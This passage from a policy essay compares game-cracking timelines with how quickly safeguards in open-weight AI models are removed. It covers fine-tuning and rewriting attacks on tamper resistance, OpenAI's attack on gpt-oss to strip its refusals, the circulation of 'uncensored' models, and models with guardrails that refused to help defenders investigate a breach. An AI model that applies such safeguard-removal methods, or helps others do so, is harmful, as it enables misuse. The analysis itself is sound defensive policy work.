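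Some of these safeguards fail even without fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simple, well-known methods that involve no training to get past defences against fine-tuning. The success rate rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. A safeguard that survives 1,000 steps of training may therefore fail immediately against a bypass, much as Denuvo's virtualized code did not stop a hypervisor. For safeguards added after the main training, developers often report tamper resistance of thousands of steps, but the most that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues.

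### Leaving the knowledge out

A more promising approach is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. The milder version, in a later phase, passed them to a small classifier model that kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

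The filtered models withstood the attack described above, which used 305 million tokens, far more than any earlier safeguard had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also did not restore the missing knowledge, as one would expect if the models had never learned it.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, they did about as well as the unfiltered models. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. They note that an attacker who can already find the right passage may not need much help from a model, so this bypass matters most when the hard part is putting many passages together.

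The main result has come under attack this autumn. One can rewrite a model's parameters so that all its outputs stay the same but it learns faster or more slowly in later training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, did this to the published *Deep Ignorance* models and then trained them on WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps:

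| Accuracy after training (percent) | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered model | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered model, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered model, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

The rewriting needs almost no computing power and no extra data, yet it removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. It also made an unfiltered model look as resistant as a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that, after accounting for the effects of rewriting, filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

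That somewhat overstates their results. On new questions the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from about 15 points to 6, and each figure is an average of only three runs that differed by several points. Models can also answer many of the questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP, so a model that reaches 54 percent may have learned more about answering multiple-choice questions than about biology. But the criticism of step counts is sound, because if an attacker can easily change how fast a model learns, the number of steps it withstands in its published form overstates its resistance.

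Two other papers from 2026 report much larger effects from interventions during training, both using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing to learn medicine as they would have without filtering, and the effect grew with model size. This factor seems to describe training on filtered data, though, and someone who fine-tunes the finished model directly on medical texts would probably face a much smaller obstacle.

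Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that obstacle in *DETER*. Besides filtering the data, they suppressed medical knowledge at intervals during training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This is a big relative improvement, but if an attack cost $100 after filtering alone, a 20-fold increase would bring it to only $2,000. Neither result has yet undergone the kind of hostile retesting that TAR and *Deep Ignorance* did.

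Developers of biological models also rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a DNA model whose training data leave out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The study trains protein models of several sizes on differently filtered data and measures how much computing it takes to restore what is missing. How this amount grows with model size matters because the models in most of these experiments are far smaller than the best open-weight ones. Larger models could take more computing to alter, since each training step uses more, but they also learn from fewer examples and may be able to infer missing facts from related ones.

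### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which most attackers would not have.

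The team easily removed the refusals with further training that rewarded compliance, which cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0 percent without lowering the model's scores on general tests. Adding skill was much harder. To improve the model's skill in biology, the team trained it to search the web and gave it material from experts, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find.

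The biology results show the difference between the two tasks. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model did better than human experts, so the released model must already have had much of the necessary knowledge. On finding errors in laboratory procedures, where refusals were not the main problem, the altered model fell short of experts despite the extra training. Across OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one, by one point.

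Training for cyberattacks achieved even less. The original model never refused these tasks, so refusals weren't hiding any of its ability. Training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and neither the original nor the trained model could break into a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. For biology, that level means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. The conclusion depends on how good OpenAI's attack was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better one might exist, since they used small training sets and simple tools and did not try restoring the biology texts that had been filtered out. OpenAI also had an interest in finding the release safe,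 although publishing the method makes it easier for others to check.

gpt-oss passed mainly because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about whether safeguards work. A stronger model with the same safeguards could fail the same test. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in training, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Partial filtering apparently left enough for the model to learn from.

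### Altered models in circulation

People share altered models as they share cracks, so once one person has disabled a model's safeguards, others don't have to do it themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face have trouble finding and removing models that break their rules, and removing one does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

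Time-to-crack for a model would be the time from its release to the first public version without working refusals. Exact figures are hard to give because nobody seems to keep a dated list of altered models, as CrackWatch does for cracked games. People were using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by January 2025, and in August Wallace and colleagues cited three "uncensored" versions of it or of smaller models derived from it. The first therefore took seven months at most, and probably much less, because removing refusals takes little work. OpenAI had an altered version of gpt-oss before it released the model, just as a bypass for Pragmata existed before that game's release, but OpenAI kept its version private.

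Attackers can also reuse their work more easily than Denuvo's crackers can, because most open-weight language models have similar designs and the same fine-tuning software works on many of them. In *TamperBench*, one type of attack worked best on 14 of the 21 models. For a new model with ordinary refusals, the research $R$ in the earlier formula for crack times is therefore close to zero, and the model-specific work $G$ may take an afternoon.

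A damaged model is harder to recognize than a broken crack. A game with a bad crack usually crashes or stops at some point, and players complain, but an altered model may answer every request fluently and be wrong more often than before. When Hossain and colleagues ran their attacks without regard to the loss of ability, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59 percent to 18 percent, although the attack looked like a success on the measure of harmfulness. Someone who wants rude jokes would hardly notice, but someone trying to follow a laboratory procedure might waste weeks on bad advice, much as people wasted evenings burning discs of the early Spyro patches.

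A game's crack only has to recover what every buyer's copy already calculates, such as a constant in a damage formula. Removing a model's refusals is similar, because the knowledge is already in the parameters. If the developer filtered that knowledge out of the training data well, the attacker has to supply it by finding suitable texts, training the model on them and checking whether its answers are right. The computing may cost only a few hundred dollars, but choosing the texts and judging the answers take expertise that many attackers lack. None of the experiments on filtering measured how long those two steps take.

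## When a delay would reduce harm from released AI

Twelve weeks without a crack protects nearly all the revenue a game could have lost to piracy. If the safeguards in an open-weight AI model hold for the same 12 weeks, the delay might prevent most of the harm or none of it, depending on what changes before the safeguards fail.

### What twelve weeks prevent

Let $h(t)$ be the harm that people would do in week $t$ after release if the model had no safeguards. Let $H$ be the week after which the model no longer matters, for example because everyone has a better one. If the safeguards hold until week $T$, they prevent this share of the harm:

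$$A(T) = \frac{\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}{\int_0^H h(t)\,dt}$$

On the loss curve for games, the revenue at risk falls exponentially at a rate of 0.231 a week, so a 12-week delay protects $1 - e^{-0.231 \times 12}$, or 94 percent, of that revenue. If the harm from a released AI model stays level for three years, the same delay prevents 12 ÷ 156, or 8 percent, of it. If better defences reduce the harm exponentially at a rate of 0.02 a week, the delay prevents 22 percent of the three-year total.

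Harm can also grow as people get better at using a model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 from that June. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that further training raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Anyone with GLM-5.2's parameters and enough computing power could have tried something similar. If weekly harm grows steadily from zero during the first year after release and then stays level for two more years, about 1 percent of the three-year total occurs in the first 12 weeks.

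| How the protected value changes | Share saved by a 12-week delay |
|---|---|
| Game revenue, falling at 0.231 a week | 94% |
| Harm falling at 0.02 a week for three years | 22% |
| Level harm for three years after release | 8% |
| Harm that grows for a year after release, then stays level for two | 1% |
| Level harm for three years after the safeguards fail | 0% |

The last row assumes that the harm starts in full whenever the safeguards fail and that nothing changes in the meantime. The delay then postpones the three years of harm by 12 weeks but does not shorten them. This would happen if, for instance, nobody improved defences until the first attacks.

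A delay that prevents only a small percentage of the harm can still prevent a lot of it. If people would use a model for $100 million of fraud a year, at a constant rate, a 12-week delay prevents $23 million of fraud. Suppose a rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards 17 weeks after the first one. The first model can add to the harm only during those 17 weeks, so the delay prevents 71 percent of the added harm, which is still $23 million. A developer that quotes a percentage should therefore also explain what it is a percentage of.

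### How long defenders have

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer". Training the world's best model costs more each year, but matching a given level of ability gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. Toner concludes that a model able to help a novice attack a power grid will eventually become widely available, and that trying to prevent this forever would require increasingly intrusive controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck.

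Toner would rather use the buffer to build defences, and lengthen it where possible. Slowing the spread of a capability for a limited time lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting the capability earlier, so that people start preparing sooner. A safeguard that delays misuse slows the spread, but it helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, illustrate what preparation could involve with the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets. The company can make staff names and addresses harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can access sensitive files (defence), and put false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). All of these measures continue to work after a model's safeguards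 have failed. To choose among them, society has to identify the risk, compare possible responses, carry them out and measure the results. Bernardi and colleagues warn that this can be slow, since society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking.

Defenders currently have a few months before open-weight models match closed models at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by testing models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and got about as far in the network attacks as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

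Epoch AI gives slightly different figures. Its *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in early 2026, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. The two organisations used different tests and models, so it is hard to say whether the gap is shrinking. For hacking, a range of four to seven months, or about 17 to 30 weeks, seems reasonable. Another 12 weeks would lengthen that gap by 40 to 70 percent, provided nobody else released an equally capable open-weight model first.

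The gap also depends on the skill. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding known flaws in source code than Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent. By then, defenders had no time left to prepare for a released model that could find flaws this well, but they still had some before one could exploit flaws as well as the best closed models.

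### Whether defenders can use the time

The best evidence so far comes from software patching. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in about a month.

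Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the time to fix security bugs. It fixed 423 in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and Mozilla's improved methods of using them, so early access explains only part of the increase.

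Volunteers who maintain open-source software had more trouble. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to them, and they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes dated from after the start of September.

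These figures probably make the defenders look slower than they are. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objects that the public records leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. The records are also inconsistent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings and its ledger only 202. Just a tenth of the findings had reached the ledger by then, because people had to check each one first. Many maintainers had not fixed their bugs because nobody had told them yet. Even 421 fixes in five months would be a small share of more than 26,000 findings, although some of those were false alarms or minor.

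A simple example shows how much the speed of patching matters. Suppose a model can find 100 exploitable flaws in a widely used program, and defenders with early access fix five a week. They need 20 weeks to fix everything. If attackers get the model on the same day as the defenders, the flaws are open to attack for a total of 1,000 flaw-weeks (an average of 50 open flaws over 20 weeks). If attackers get it 12 weeks later, only 40 flaws remain, and the total is 160. The delay has removed 84 percent of the exposure. In general, if fixing everything takes $D$ weeks and the delay lasts $T$, the share removed is

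$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{T}{D}\right)^2$$

At one fix a week, $D$ is 100 and the same 12-week delay removes only 23 percent. If defenders start only after the first attack, the delay removes nothing, however fast they work. Mozilla resembles the fast case and many volunteer projects resemble the slow one, so giving maintainers money and staff could reduce harm more than making a model's safeguards last a few weeks longer.

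A fix protects users only after they install it, and AI has made the wait more dangerous. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them by itself. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, whose parameters are public, had done the same for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents weaken the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready, because they can find the flaw from public clues. A delay therefore has to be long enough for developers to write fixes and for users to install them.

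Most biological defences take longer. Toner, who stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. A company that already sells DNA might introduce a screening rule within 12 weeks. A new vaccine programme takes years, and a 12-week delay would cover only about an eighth of a two-year programme. Such a delay is therefore much more useful against hacking than against biological weapons, unless the biological defences are nearly ready when the model is released.

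Even if nobody prepares, safeguards may also deter casual misuse, because someone with a passing interest in an attack may give up after a few refusals. But current models' safeguards are easy to get past. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in late June that people on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks.

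### Arguments against relying on delay

A developer can't take back an open-weight model after the safeguards fail. A publisher can't recall a cracked game either, but it loses very little if the crack appears after the launch window, whereas a model could still be dangerous years later. That lasting danger is a strong objection to releasing a model whose misuse could kill many people. The objection is weaker when the developer will release the model anyway, because 12 weeks with a safeguard are better than none.

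Well-funded attackers may also succeed much earlier than the public record suggests, since only one of them has to succeed. If ten groups each have a 5 percent chance of removing a safeguard in any given week, the chance that none has succeeded after 12 weeks is about 0.2 percent. They have no reason to publish their work. A private crack of a game costs the publisher perhaps one sale, but a private copy of a dangerous model may be all an attacker needs. The date of the first public altered copy is therefore only the latest possible date for the protection's first failure.

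One reply is that governments and rich criminal groups can already hire experts, so a model adds less to their abilities. The delay would matter most for people with little skill or money, who have to wait for someone else to share an altered copy. Protection that stops only these people is still useful if they account for most of the expected harm, as they might in fraud, but it is much less useful if one competent group could cause most of the damage.

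An attacker can also download a protected model and store it until someone finds a way to remove the safeguards, perhaps with the help of better AI. Toner raises the related possibility that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. But an attacker who stores a model for three years will probably have access to a better one by then. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The stored model would still be useful if it had an ability that later open-weight models lacked, for example because their developers had filtered their training data more carefully.

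A claimed delay could even increase harm by persuading a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have kept back. Let $s$ be the share of harm that the delay prevents, and $q$ the probability that the developer would not have released the model without it. If the developer would have released it anyway, the delay reduces the harm by $s$. If not, the release adds the remaining $1 - s$. The expected change in harm is

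$$q(1 - s) - (1 - q)s = q - s$$

so the safeguard makes matters worse on average whenever $q$ is greater than $s$. With level harm over three years, $s$ is 8 percent, and the delay does more harm than good if there is more than an 8 percent chance that it tipped the decision. With harm falling at 0.02 a week, the limit is 22 percent. This ignores the benefits of the release, which may be large, and the chance that a rival would soon publish a similar model anyway. It does show why a short delay is a poor reason to release a dangerous model. In the United States, the decision seems to rest largely with the developer, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

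Delay can also hold back defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a 2026 breach involving OpenAI's models, because guardrails stopped the leading American models from helping. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. Both points are fair, and together they favour giving defenders access before attackers. A safeguard inside a public model cannot do this because it applies to everyone alike.

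### Holding the model back instead

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a small version, because it worried about misuse such as fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model and how to detect the text it produced.

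OpenAI's planned delay of the full GPT-2 model lasted nearly nine months, but two researchers from Brown University published their own replica in August, after about six. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence of whether the delay prevented harm, since GPT-2 was not very capable by later standards and might have done little damage anyway. But the replica does show that a developer controls the delay only until someone else builds an equivalent model.

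Leaks can end a staged release even sooner. Bernardi and colleagues write that someone leaked Meta's Llama online one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Any of the many people who received the parameters could copy them. Giving users access through the developer's server avoids this risk because they never receive the parameters, though someone could still steal them from the developer.

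Anthropic used server access for Mythos Preview. In May 2026 it said that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It released Fable 5, which has safeguards, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch and 18 days after that statement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It gave a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

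Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3 was shorter, and unlike Anthropic, Z.ai could not undo the release afterwards. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, it tested the model and gave selected security partners access, while ordinary customers could already use it through Z.ai's paid services. Z.ai acknowledged that once the parameters were released, it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

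The two-week delay covered less than a sixth of the 90 days that software developers conventionally get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. At the launch, Z.ai had published 53 of the flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and was keeping another 2,383 secret until developers could fix them, according to baeke.info (2026). A longer delay might have worked, because Z.ai had no close open-weight rival in this skill. Kimi K3, which equalled GLM-5.3 in general ability, scored only 32.2 percent on ExploitBench.

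| | Safeguards in public parameters | Access through a server | Parameters published later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end the delay | Anyone who removes the safeguards | The developer, a thief or a rival | The developer, a thief or a rival |
| Can the developer extend it? | No | Yes | Yes, until publication |
| Can defenders get fuller access first? | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer arranges it |
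| Can others run and change the model at once? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | No | Yes | Only before publication |

If a developer wants to give defenders 12 weeks, keeping the parameters private for 12 weeks is more reliable than publishing them with a safeguard it expects to last that long. The drawback is that people who need to run the model privately or adapt it have to wait. A developer can also do both. If it waits 12 weeks and the safeguard then lasts another two, defenders get 14 weeks. Most of that time comes from the wait, and the developer shouldn't use the safeguard to justify a shorter one.

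### Estimating the delay and planning for its end

Before a release, a developer can hire teams to attack the model and record how long each takes, much as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss. The fastest team's time is a better guide than the average. The developer should also allow every method a real attacker could use, including bypasses, and report working time as well as training steps.

Even if no team removes the safeguard during testing, the result is only weak evidence that it will last. If the teams work for a total of $E$ team-weeks without success, and their chance of success is the same every week, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit of about $3/E$ successes per team-week, at 95 percent confidence. Five teams working for eight weeks make 40 team-weeks, so the limit is 0.075. At that limit, 20 equally capable groups attacking the published model would succeed an average of 1.5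 times a week, and the first success would take less than five days on average.

To support a claim that its safeguard would last an average of 12 weeks against those 20 groups, the developer would need 720 team-weeks of failed attacks, such as 20 teams working for 36 weeks. That test would delay the release by three times as long as the safeguard is supposed to last. The safeguard may also be weaker than a short test suggests, because attackers who spend the first weeks on research are more likely to succeed later. A developer can reasonably report how much effort its safeguard withstood, but it should not turn that into a promised number of weeks.

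The time defenders need is easier to estimate. The developer can ask the people responsible for the most exposed systems how long they take to write a fix and how long their users take to install it. If the answers are six and eight weeks, a 12-week delay leaves the slower users exposed for two weeks. The developer could then wait 14 weeks or help those users update faster.

A delay can end early if somebody removes the safeguards, steals the parameters or publishes an equally capable model. The developer should decide in advance how it will notice each of these and whom it will tell. It could watch the sites where people share altered models, and give defenders a contact who can warn them the same day. If it is keeping flaws secret, it may need to tell the affected developers at once instead of waiting for a complete report. It should also postpone the release of any stronger model that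 relies on the same safeguard. Bernardi and colleagues' remedies, such as backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting a power grid, matter most once the delay has ended, because they reduce the damage from attacks that succeed.

A developer that has not yet released a model's parameters can also make publication depend on the defenders' progress. Z.ai set a two-week delay in advance, but it could instead have waited until the developers of the most important programs had fixed the serious flaws and most of their users had installed the updates. Such a condition has to be narrow, because waiting for every open-source project could take years at the pace VulnCheck recorded. It also needs a review date well within the four to seven months that open-weight models currently take to catch up, because another company may release a comparable model before the condition is met.
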